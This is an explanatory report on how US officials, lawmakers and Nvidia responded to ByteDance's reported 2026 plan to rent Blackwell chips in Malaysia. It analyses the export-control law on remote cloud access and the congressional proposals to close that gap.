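# How US officials, lawmakers and Nvidia responded to ByteDance's access to Blackwell chips in Malaysia

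## The March 2026 report and the export rules then in force

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, also makes chatbots, video generators and other artificial intelligence (AI) products. It needs large numbers of specialised processors to build and run them, and the best of these come from the American designer Nvidia. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By March 2026 no one could lawfully sell China a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. On 12 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance would rent about 36,000 B200s located in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company that owns computers and sells time on them.

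US rules barred the sale of Blackwell chips to China but did not clearly stop a Chinese company from paying to use them elsewhere. Critics call this the cloud loophole, and a more neutral name is the "remote-access gap". Remote access means using a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip. Nvidia immediately defended ByteDance's access, and a congressional committee cited it when asking for a new law. A Commerce Department rule on remote access took effect in November 2026.

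### The deal

Jon Emont and Liza Lin wrote the Journal's article, relying on people familiar with the matter for its central facts. Tanna and Christy, who summarised it for Reuters the same day, put the project at about 500 Blackwell computing systems, or some 36,000 chips, with a likely hardware cost of more than $2.5 billion. Each system is a rack, a cabinet in which Nvidia links 72 B200 chips to work as one large machine, so 500 racks hold 36,000 chips. The cost comes to about $5 million a rack, or roughly $70,000 for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment.

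According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani would own and operate the cluster, and Aivres, a company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, would supply it. ByteDance planned to rent the cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide. That purpose is plausible on its face, since ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, has sizeable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, and owns five of the 50 most popular consumer AI apps in a January ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. But no technical limit would stop ByteDance from training a model on the cluster and later releasing it in China, and none of these accounts mentions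 a contract term that would.

In March the cluster was still a plan, though initial payments had reportedly gone out. The version of the Reuters story in The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026) gave the cost as what the hardware could come to if the plan went ahead. ByteDance was also reportedly considering a second site, a data centre in Indonesia with more than 7,000 B200s. The arrangement avoided a purchase of chips by ByteDance, but some coverage blurred this. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) correctly describes ByteDance as hiring computing power, but its headline refers to buying chips.

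Aolani was a small company for a project of this size. A group of investors, including the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures, set it up in late 2023, and company registry documents cited by the Journal show a holding structure in the Cayman Islands. It was a "tier-1" cloud partner of Nvidia, which brings certification and priority access to new chips. Since February 2025 it had leased servers in Malaysia to ByteDance, using H100 chips from the generation before Blackwell. Its spokesman told the Journal that it operated with about $100 million worth of hardware. The new cluster would therefore cost about twenty-five times as much as Aolani's existing hardware, and Tom's Hardware noted that it was not clear who was paying. The source of the money matters because a cloud company with its own capital and many customers is more independent than one whose largest asset exists because a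 single customer asked for it.

Aolani later announced rapid growth, but its figures fit poorly with those reported in March. In a press release of 21 September 2026 about a new agreement with Nvidia, Aolani (2026) said that it would deploy 22,000 more graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that includes the B200) in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of over 48,000. Without the new chips, the total is about 26,000, which is 10,000 fewer than the Malaysian cluster alone was supposed to hold. The cluster may have been smaller than the Journal's sources expected, or Aolani may not have counted all of it. A month later, the company had signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia. That would raise its planned total there from about 80 megawatts committed in 2026 to as much as 580 by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore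 firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).

### What the companies confirmed

The number of chips, the price, the role of Aivres, the payments and ByteDance's intentions all rest on the Journal's unnamed sources. Aolani told Reuters that it "adheres fully to all applicable export control regulations" and that it aimed to serve multiple companies across Asia and globally. According to The Decoder, the company also said that its customers do not own the chips and have no claims over them. In these statements, Aolani neither confirmed nor denied the reported 36,000 chips. It seems to have thought the legal question depended on who had a claim to the hardware, since a customer without one has not, on the face of it, received an export.

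Nvidia said that it vets every cloud partner and that the export rules were designed to allow clouds outside the controlled countries. ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The accounts of the Journal's article in Reuters, Tom's Hardware and The Decoder include statements about the deal only from Nvidia and Aolani, and none from Commerce Department officials or members of Congress. Tom's Hardware described the department's export control bureau as "on board" but quoted nobody from the bureau, and the phrase probably reflects only the lack of an obvious legal obstacle.

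### Licences, destinations and headquarters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US export controls, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, such as when one firm in Malaysia hands a controlled machine to another. If an item needs an export licence, the seller must get the government's permission before exporting, re-exporting or transferring it. Whether it needs one depends on the item, its destination and its recipient, and sometimes on what the recipient will do with it. A licence requirement based on the item's use is called an end-use control.

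The controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The policy that applied in March 2026 had taken effect on 15 January, under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under this policy, the treatment of a chip bound for China depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and its memory bandwidth. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can exchange data with its memory. If a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS considers each application to ship it from the United States to China or Macau on its merits, provided that the exporter meets a list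 of conditions. Nvidia's H200, an older model, is below both limits. The B200 exceeds both, and for such chips BIS applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses an application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption.

In November 2025, the Trump administration blocked Nvidia from shipping even the B30A, a deliberately weakened Blackwell chip, to China, according to The Decoder. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the administration was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s, though Nvidia had not accepted the proposed conditions for their use. By renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia, ByteDance could therefore use a better chip than any it could realistically expect to import.

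Tom's Hardware reported that exports of Nvidia's AI chips to Malaysia typically needed no BIS licence, although sellers still had to carry out compliance checks and particular cases could require a licence. Malaysia is not in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. That list includes China, and the chip controls add Macau to it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule took some limited steps toward restricting cloud access, but the second Trump administration suspended the rule before it took effect (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*).

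Under the January policy, the presumption of denial covers any entity with its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, and any entity whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, wherever the entity itself is located. This headquarters test is meant to prevent a Chinese company from avoiding a destination-based rule by opening an office in Kuala Lumpur and ordering the chips from there. ByteDance used a Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, to gain the use of more than 2,000 B200s in a Norwegian data centre belonging to the British cloud company Nscale, according to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway*. If Spring had applied to buy those chips, the presumption of denial would still have applied, because its parent is Chinese. Spring rented them instead, and in 2025 it supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue.

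The Malaysian plan followed the same pattern. The buyer was Aolani, and the accounts of the Journal's article do not place its headquarters, or those of a parent company, in China. ByteDance would have failed the test if it had been the buyer. Its name did not trigger a separate prohibition either. Tom's Hardware pointed out that ByteDance was on neither the Entity List, the government's register of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements, nor the corresponding list of military end users.

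BIS's January policy on H200 exports to China addressed remote use. An exporter applying for a licence had to name any remote users who were in China, Macau or six other listed countries, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one of them. It also had to show that the recipient would screen its customers to prevent unauthorised use of the chips. These conditions were part of the licence application, so they did not apply to shipments to Malaysia that required no licence. A Chinese company could therefore use a whole cluster of chips newer than the H200 in Malaysia without being named on any form.

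### Renting and diversion

Renting chips is easily confused with smuggling them, partly because Malaysia had a reputation for smuggling. Diversion means moving a chip from its declared buyer or country to a forbidden one, and it usually involves deception. The Decoder cites a report from late 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training its models on thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had taken out of Southeast Asian data centres and shipped to China. On 19 March 2026, a week after the Journal's article, US prosecutors announced charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates. According to *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional panel on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, the three allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China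 and deceived auditors with dummy machines and fabricated documents. The equipment ByteDance meant to rent was worth about the same amount. In November 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre.

In all three cases the hardware ended up in China, or allegedly did, and the remedies in use were aimed at the movement of hardware. Malaysia began requiring permits for US high-performance chips in July 2025 to stop their onward shipment, but such permits don't affect chips that stay in the country. AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025) describes Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there.

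Tan gives two examples of Chinese companies that rented Blackwell chips abroad before ByteDance did. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 of them through a data centre in Indonesia to train AI systems for financial and scientific work, as the Journal reported in November 2025. In December 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to pay a cloud company in Japan $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200s. Tan doubts that INF Tech had enough chips to train a new frontier model rather than adapt an existing one. That doubt applies less easily to ByteDance, whose Malaysian cluster would have been more than fifteen times as large as INF Tech's and more than twice the size of Tencent's.

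## Nvidia's defence and whether the law supported it

Nvidia defended the Malaysian arrangement on 12 March 2026, the day the Journal reported it. A spokesperson told Reuters that, "by design", the export rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside ...", and that winning those clouds' business would bring "tens of billions of dollars and high paying jobs home". In a longer statement to Tom's Hardware, the spokesperson said that Nvidia's field operations, finance and compliance teams must all clear a cloud company before it can receive Nvidia products, either directly or through a server maker. The spokesperson also argued that export controls had already surrendered China, the world's second-largest commercial market, to foreign rivals, and warned against America making "the same mistake across all of Asia".

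Nvidia made claims about the law, its own checks and the American economy. A Malaysian company was free to run a cloud on Nvidia chips, and none of the coverage suggested otherwise. Whether a Chinese company could rent a very large part of such a cloud was a harder question, and Nvidia's legal claim did not address it. Nvidia did not mention ByteDance or Chinese customers in the quoted statements.

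Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese companies' use of American AI chips through the cloud was "completely legal under the current export rules framework". Its description of BIS as "on board" was an inference from those rules, not a statement by the bureau. It also speculated that Aolani's older H100 cluster had been a test of whether US regulators would object, and that they had shown their consent by granting the necessary licences. But the same article reported that such shipments to Malaysia typically needed no licence. If none was needed, BIS had none to grant, and we can infer little from its silence about its view of the deal.

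### BIS's position that cloud service is not an export

The legal claim involves two events. A chip is shipped to Malaysia, which counts as an export or a re-export, and a customer elsewhere later uses it over a network. BIS addressed this kind of remote use in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the bureau reads its rules on a given set of facts. BIS (2009) concluded that selling computing power over the internet did not fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer.

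On this view, the customer sends in data and gets results back while the machine stays where it is. The provider does not become the exporter of those results if the customer takes them abroad, and it has no duty to ask the customer's nationality. It can still export something by accident if it sends the customer controlled software, or manuals and instructions that are not publicly available. But if Aolani only lets ByteDance's engineers run programs on B200s in Malaysia, no chip moves and, on the 2009 reasoning, Aolani exports nothing.

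BIS kept to this reasoning in later letters. In 2011 it concluded that a cloud provider needed no special licences for foreign IT staff with access to a network on which customers kept controlled data, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client alert *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) answered a company's question about software that customers use on a distant server without downloading it. It concluded that the software is not exported, since the foreign user only sends data to the server and receives processed data back. Foreign government users who would have needed a licence to receive certain encryption software could therefore use it on an American server without one.

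Cloud companies relied on these letters. Wise and two colleagues at the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in January 2026 that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, and that the industry had based its compliance on that understanding for nearly twenty years.

Some of the letters' limits matter for a deal like ByteDance's. BIS based the 2009 opinion on a description of scattered machines working as a pool, in which the provider could not see what its customers were running or tell which machine had served which customer. It warned that different facts might bring different obligations. ByteDance's plan differed because the customer was known by name and meant to use some 500 racks of a single type, all in one country, that Aolani was apparently going to acquire for the purpose. Latham & Watkins also point out that BIS never intended the letters as a complete set of rules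 for cloud computing and addressed them to providers, largely leaving aside the duties of customers.

The 2009 opinion also shows that BIS could attach conditions about future users to a shipment of hardware, even though it did not regulate the rental of that hardware. At the time, a standing permission called License Exception APP let sellers ship certain computers abroad without an individual licence. One condition was that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the machines, "either physically or computationally". BIS wrote that this condition stayed with a computer even if its new owner used it to provide a service outside the EAR, except in pools of machines where nobody could identify which one a user had reached. In January 2026, BIS attached similar conditions to H200s going to China, but not to B200s going to Malaysia.

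This makes "by design" only partly true. Latham & Watkins trace the gap to a definition of "export" that predates the modern internet and rests on the assumption that goods travel physically and are used on the spot. Whoever wrote it can hardly have meant to let Chinese companies rent Blackwell chips. But BIS knew that its own letters did not cover cloud services when it repeatedly expanded its chip controls after October 2022, and by March 2026 it had passed up several chances to close the gap.

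On the reported facts, neither the headquarters test nor the Entity List barred Aolani's purchase. Placing ByteDance on the Entity List might not have stopped it from renting either, because the list requires licences for items and BIS did not consider a rental to be the supply of an item. However, few American suppliers would have wanted to rely on that interpretation.

### The policy statement of May 2025

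BIS issued a policy statement on AI training on 13 May 2025, ten months before the Journal's article, and presented it as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. BIS (2025) wrote that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence work or work on weapons of mass destruction in China and other D:5 countries. It described three situations in which someone might need a licence.

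In the first, a company sells chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models "for or on behalf of" a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. In the second, a cloud provider that already has the chips starts using them for such training. The third covers "US persons", including American companies, who support the training or do contract work that may assist it. Nvidia's sale of chips for Aolani's cluster, Aolani's lease to ByteDance and any later technical help from Nvidia's engineers could each fall under one of these descriptions.

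None of this was enough by itself to require a licence. The policy statement applies only when the company also knows that the resulting AI model will serve a weapons-of-mass-destruction or military-intelligence purpose or user. For example, if Nvidia learned that ByteDance would use the Malaysian cluster to train a video generator for the public, the policy statement would not require a licence, even though a Chinese company would be training a model on chips that it could not buy. If Nvidia learned instead that ByteDance had agreed to build a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency, the licence requirement might apply, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

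The cases in between are less clear, because "knowledge" in the EAR covers more than certainty. It includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, and BIS added that companies may not blind themselves to the facts to avoid a licence. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025), another law firm's alert, treats this as the real message of the policy statement. The firm expected BIS to bring future cases against companies that went ahead despite seeing strong warning signs. Still, a general possibility that China's armed forces might benefit from a capable Chinese model does not amount to a high probability that they will use a particular one. None of the March coverage reported evidence of a military purpose for ByteDance's cluster.

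The statement also covers only training, which BIS defines as feeding large quantities of data into a model and using optimisation algorithms to improve its performance. Running a finished model to answer people's requests is outside that definition. ByteDance reportedly wanted the cluster for research and development and to meet customer demand, so the statement probably would not have covered part of the planned work.

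Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that the documents BIS published that May were guidance, not regulations, but raised the standard of knowledge and care that the bureau expected from industry. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that might support weapons or military intelligence for Chinese parties, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". A cloud company like Aolani, whose business is renting out American chips, could therefore lose its supply even if it followed the rules.

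After May 2025, the 2009 position still applied to ordinary commercial work, with an exception for some military uses. Part of that exception dated from 2009, when BIS wrote that an American provider needed a licence for any service it knew would directly assist certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

The policy statement did introduce one idea that is hard to reconcile with the earlier letters. BIS described a transfer within a country as "a change in end use or end user", and it applied this description to chips that a cloud provider already had and kept. In 2009 it had reasoned that nothing passes from the provider to the customer. If a change of customer can be a transfer even when the chips stay in place, then renting them out may count as a transfer. BIS limited the consequences to military cases in 2025, but they would be much wider if the same idea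 were applied to every Chinese customer.

### The dispute over rentals before November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, requires licences for many of the arrangements that Nvidia had defended. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) warns that the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access.

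BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It says that "at present" a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau, or for entities with an ultimate parent there. Data centres that were already supplying significant amounts of computing power to such companies and want to continue must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".

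Much depends on what "for" means. If it refers to the company that buys or receives the chips, the sentence only restates the headquarters test, and Aolani's purchase passes. But "for" could also cover chips that one company buys for another to use. ByteDance had reportedly planned the Malaysian cluster together with Aolani, and someone had already made initial payments. On the wider reading, a supplier that knew about these arrangements was shipping chips for ByteDance and needed a licence in March 2026, even if Aolani was the buyer.

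The wider reading has some support. Renting chips from a foreign company can defeat the purpose of the headquarters test just as well as buying them through a foreign subsidiary can. The 2025 policy statement shows that BIS was prepared to treat a change of user as a transfer. The advisory opinions concern the service that a provider sells to its customers. They give a chip seller no assurance that it may ignore what it knows about the customer for whom the provider is buying. BIS (2026) also presented the new rule as a defence of existing restrictions, describing its aim in a press release as making sure that nobody could circumvent them through remote computing in third countries.

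Most of the evidence suggests that the law allowed remote access to the chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes, from the opinions of 2009 and 2014, that US export controls before the rule did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence. Latham & Watkins had reached much the same view in March, before BIS published the rule, writing that countries of concern could not receive the chips but were generally not prevented from remotely using chips located elsewhere. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that wants tighter controls, likewise describes Chinese companies getting access to American computing power while the companies involved followed the export rules.

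Some of the arrangement's opponents in Congress understood the law the same way. Latham & Watkins quote Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the bill on remote access, as saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on advanced chips remotely. When the rule came out, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised it for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The word "loophole" normally implies that the law allowed the practice. These statements are weaker evidence than the lawyers' analyses, because anyone who wants a new law or regulation has a reason to describe the old one as powerless.

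The content of the November rule gives a stronger reason to doubt the wider reading. BIS describes the restrictions as new. They apply only when a data centre supplies a significant volume of computing power, and they exempt commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts on social media. If every shipment of advanced chips for a Chinese tenant had already required a licence, these limits would have loosened the law for small rentals and recommender systems, which would be strange in a rule meant to tighten it. The 90-day period is also hard to explain if the data centres had already been breaking the law, since agencies do not usually let offenders apply for permission to continue.

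When BIS wrote "at present" in November 2026, it had recently restated the headquarters test in guidance of 31 May, but whether the test had been fully in force before then was disputed. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear which parts of BIS's older guidance survived after May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, because that rule had absorbed or reinforced some of them. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported in June that a gap in enforcement might have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips outright for eighteen months, and that Trump officials disputed whether there had been any gap. If it was uncertain in March whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to buy chips, it is hard to argue that an unrelated landlord clearly needed one.

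The dispute has practical consequences because General Prohibition 10 forbids people to deal in an item when they know that someone has broken the export rules with it. According to Hughes Hubbard, BIS reads this provision to cover using the item as well as buying or financing it. If chips reached a data centre without a required licence, the data centre's operator, the customer renting the chips and the bank lending against them may all be exposed if they know of the violation. In the opening explanation of the rule, BIS threatens existing providers only with future restrictions. But a company that accepts BIS's description of the earlier law would be conceding both that it needs to apply for a licence and that it may already be exposed under General Prohibition 10.

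On this evidence, Nvidia was probably right about the law in March 2026. Without a US licence, a supplier could sell B200s to a genuinely non-Chinese cloud company in Malaysia, and that company could rent them to ByteDance for ordinary commercial work. The weakest point in Nvidia's position was that the hardware was closely tied to a single Chinese customer, a circumstance BIS's letters did not address. The November rule did not completely overturn the older doctrine. In Wiley's reading, BIS narrowed it considerably by putting the licence requirement on the chips, but left cloud service itself outside the definition of an export.

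### What Nvidia's checks could show

Nvidia's assurance about vetting addresses a different worry, that chips sold to an obscure company might disappear or end up with a forbidden user. Some senators distrusted company assurances of this kind. According to Nvidia's statement to Tom's Hardware, three of its departments examine a cloud company before it receives any products. The finance team presumably checks whether the company can pay, and the field operations team whether it can run the equipment. These checks are useful for a firm that plans to grow as fast as Aolani, but they mostly concern Aolani itself rather than ByteDance, the customer renting its chips.

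In guidance on preventing diversion, published with its May 2025 policy statement, BIS had told sellers to look further than that. The guidance listed eleven new "red flags", or warning signs that a seller should investigate before going ahead. According to Hughes Hubbard, one is that a cloud provider, wherever it is located, cannot affirm that the users of its services are headquartered outside China. Aolani was already leasing H100 servers to ByteDance, so it could not truthfully have affirmed this. BIS also recommended additional scrutiny of data centres with the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, since they might provide enough computing power to train models for parties in countries of concern. Aolani's committed capacity in Malaysia in 2026 was about eight times that.

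A red flag obliges the seller to find out more, but it does not forbid the sale. Nvidia's compliance team very probably knew that ByteDance was involved, given the existing lease and the size of the new order. The vetting may well have worked as intended, with Nvidia identifying the customer, finding that it was on no list and concluding that the rules allowed the sale. If so, Aolani's passing does not reassure people who object to ByteDance having the chips, because Nvidia was checking for violations of the rules and they object to the rules themselves.

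Careful vetting may also bring Nvidia closer to needing a licence, because under the 2025 policy statement the requirement depends on what the company knows about a tenant's plans. BIS tried to stop companies from asking fewer questions by forbidding them to deliberately avoid such information. But a cloud provider cannot see the program that a customer runs, as the company that wrote to BIS in 2008 explained. Aolani might know that ByteDance had 36,000 chips working at full load without knowing whether they were training a chatbot, generating videos or doing something for a third party.

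ByteDance's customers make the chips' final users even harder to identify, since some might be businesses building their own products. The path would then run from Nvidia through Aivres, Aolani and ByteDance to someone Nvidia has never heard of. Nvidia's statement covers the approval of Aolani but does not mention checks on Aolani's tenants or monitoring after delivery, even though a tenant can change its plans at any time.

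### Jobs, rivals and scarce chips

The economic part of Nvidia's defence assumes that the company loses revenue when a sale is refused. That is true when a manufacturer has goods left over. But if Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, the 36,000 chips that Aolani does not receive go to the next buyer at about the same price, so Nvidia's revenue and the number of American jobs that depend on it hardly change. The refusal mainly affects who gets to use the chips. If ByteDance gets them, another company has to wait, and that company might be an American AI laboratory or a cloud provider in an allied country.

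There were signs that supply was tight. As a tier-1 partner, Aolani had priority access to Nvidia's newest chips, which is valuable mainly when other buyers have to wait. US officials worried about shortages too. Under the January policy on H200s, the Bureau of Industry and Security required exporters to certify that there was enough supply in the United States and to show that production for China would not take manufacturing capacity away from chips for American users. It also capped shipments to China at 50 percent of the volume sold to US customers. These conditions applied only to exports to China, so an American company waiting for Blackwell chips had no comparable protection against an order from Malaysia on behalf of a Chinese tenant.

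IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips from foreign clouds. It calculates that this would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent in 2026, which implies a little over 1.1 million H100-equivalents without the rentals. On this estimate, the export controls were failing to deny Chinese companies a large amount of computing power, and those companies were also a large group of customers for the clouds that buy from Nvidia.

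The chip shortage does not refute Nvidia's argument about Asia, which concerns the longer term. The shortage may end, but a cloud company that builds its data centres around another supplier's chips and trains its engineers to use them may not return to Nvidia. Nvidia's legal business in China had shrunk under the controls, and the company did not want the same to happen in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan. This is a serious argument against cutting those countries off from Nvidia's chips, but a weaker one against restricting Chinese tenants, because under such a restriction a cloud company in Malaysia could still buy B200s and rent them to everyone else.

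How much Nvidia's sales would suffer if cloud companies lost their Chinese customers depends on whether there are enough other tenants. Aolani said it aimed to serve multiple companies across Asia, but its reported expansion depended heavily on one customer. Nscale, the owner of the Norwegian data centre, had earned most of its 2025 revenue from ByteDance. For such firms, losing Chinese customers could mean cancelling much of their order from Nvidia. If other buyers were waiting for the chips, Nvidia could sell them elsewhere and the loss would fall mainly on the cloud company.

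Those cloud companies also could not switch freely to the Chinese competitors that Nvidia was presumably worried about. In a third document from May 2025, BIS warned that certain advanced chips made in China had probably been designed or produced in breach of US export rules, and that using them anywhere in the world could lead to fines, imprisonment or the loss of export privileges. Hughes Hubbard advised data centre companies that wanted to comply with US rules to stop using such chips until they had confirmation that BIS had authorised them. A Malaysian cloud company that replaced its Nvidia hardware with Chinese chips would take on a legal risk that it did not face when it rented B200s to ByteDance in March 2026.

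## What members of Congress said in reports, letters and statements

If Nvidia was right that the law allowed ByteDance's cluster, Congress had no breach to investigate, and members who objected would have had to ask for new restrictions. No individual member appears to have commented publicly on the deal in the days after the Journal reported it on 12 March 2026. Later that month, two pairs of lawmakers wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, but their letters concerned smuggling and did not mention ByteDance.

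The deal first appeared in the congressional record on 16 April, in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. A witness at the committee's hearing that day also named the deal. Lawmakers and witnesses discussed cloud access again in June, but in general terms.

### The Select Committee's report

The House Select Committee on the CCP divided its findings between "What China Can Buy" and "What China Must Steal". It put cloud access under buying, and so accepted that Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad without breaking US law. It wrote that restrictions on reaching such chips through the cloud "are non-existent". That was a fair description for ordinary commercial work, but slightly overstated, because BIS's policy statement of May 2025 could require a licence when a company knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

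The committee discussed ByteDance in Finding 3, "China bypasses AI chip export controls through the cloud". It said ByteDance was reportedly using Aolani as "an offshore compute conduit", and pointed out that the $2.5 billion build-out was roughly twenty-five times Aolani's $100 million of existing hardware. It also cited Alibaba, another large Chinese technology company, which was reportedly training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres.

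The committee cites only the Journal's article for the ByteDance example, so its report does not independently confirm the deal. It also described ByteDance as "deploying" the chips, which made the project sound further advanced than press reports had. In March the cluster was planned, and some initial payments had been made. The committee's broader claim, that Chinese firms train their best models offshore and use domestic chips largely to run finished ones, is based on a *Financial Times* article from November 2025. ByteDance may have fit that pattern only in part, because it also planned to serve customers from the Malaysian cluster.

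The word "conduit" implies that Aolani was mainly a channel for getting computing power to ByteDance, rather than an independent business with ByteDance as a customer. The cost comparison gives this some support, since such a small company is unlikely to place an order that large unless someone has promised to use the chips. But a cloud company can depend on one large customer without being controlled by it, and the committee presented no evidence about who owned or financed Aolani.

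The committee objected that the controls are based on "where a chip is shipped, rather than who ultimately uses it". This objection doesn't depend on Aolani being a front, since it would apply equally if ByteDance rented the same chips from a large, long-established cloud company. It is a little unfair to the headquarters test, which also covers who buys the chips, though not who uses them.

### The two routes the committee proposed

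The committee wanted the government to treat remote access as "functionally equivalent to an export". To do this, it recommended that Congress direct BIS to require a licence for cloud access to controlled chips. BIS would apply restrictions on US persons to cloud providers in the United States, and end-use restrictions to chips exported to other countries. The committee also recommended that Congress pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control cloud access in the same way as exports.

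Only some of this would have affected the Malaysian deal. A restriction on cloud providers in the United States would not have covered Aolani's cluster, which was in Malaysia. An end-use restriction could have applied, because B200s are subject to US export rules even there. BIS could have required a licence to send the chips to Malaysia if the supplier knew that the buyer would rent them to a Chinese company. Aivres and Nvidia would then have had to ask about Aolani's customers before shipping to find out whether they needed a licence.

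The committee wrote that the Remote Access Security Act "would simplify the implementation of cloud restrictions", but it evidently believed that BIS could do a good deal under existing law. Senator McCormick, by contrast, had said that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote training. The two positions are compatible if BIS can set conditions on a chip it controls but cannot license the cloud service. Still, the committee's position gave the Commerce Department less excuse to wait, because it did not make every restriction depend on a new law.

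The committee headed the recommendation "Prohibit Chinese entities from having cloud access", but a licence requirement amounts to a prohibition only if BIS refuses the applications. The committee did not propose a standard for reviewing applications, a minimum size below which rentals would need no licence, or an exemption for harmless uses. At one point it extended its argument to "model capability", by which it meant Chinese customers sending questions to American AI models over the internet, but its specific requests to Congress covered only access to chips.

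Cloud access was also a small part of the report. The House Select Committee on the CCP made eight findings, on subjects ranging from chipmaking equipment to the copying of American models, and one of them was about cloud access. The committee's web page announcing the report listed four findings but left that one out. The page did include the Remote Access Security Act in its list of recommendations.

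### The hearing on 16 April

The committee called its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, John Moolenaar (2026) began with smuggling, spent several sentences on the Super Micro case, and gave cloud access one sentence before returning to smuggling. He said Chinese companies were getting around export controls by "building billion-dollar AI supercomputers in countries like Malaysia" and using them remotely. This closely matches the ByteDance deal, except that Aolani was to own the machines, but he did not name either company.

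Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, asked Congress for "know your customer" rules in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026). The rules would require cloud companies to establish who is using their machines, as banks must do with account holders, to stop Chinese companies from training models on chips outside China. He cited ByteDance's plan to assemble Blackwell systems in Malaysia with Aolani, which he said showed that cloud providers needed "greater visibility into their customers".

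The example does not suit the proposal well, because Aolani already leased servers to ByteDance and knew who its customer was. Requiring Aolani to identify ByteDance would have changed nothing unless another rule specified what it had to do next. Know-your-customer rules would matter more once the government had restricted Chinese tenants, because a Chinese company might then try to rent through a front. Lokmat Times reported that Alperovitch, in his spoken remarks, also listed overseas data centres among the steps China would take to bypass the controls.

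Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave cloud access less weight. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D.* (Chan, 2026) named "access to overseas compute resources" as one likely reason Chinese AI laboratories had stayed close behind American ones, along with more efficient models, smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Chan called export controls "only partial solutions" and warned that they had pushed China to build up its own chip industry. If he is right about the causes, ending foreign rentals would slow Chinese laboratories but not stop them.

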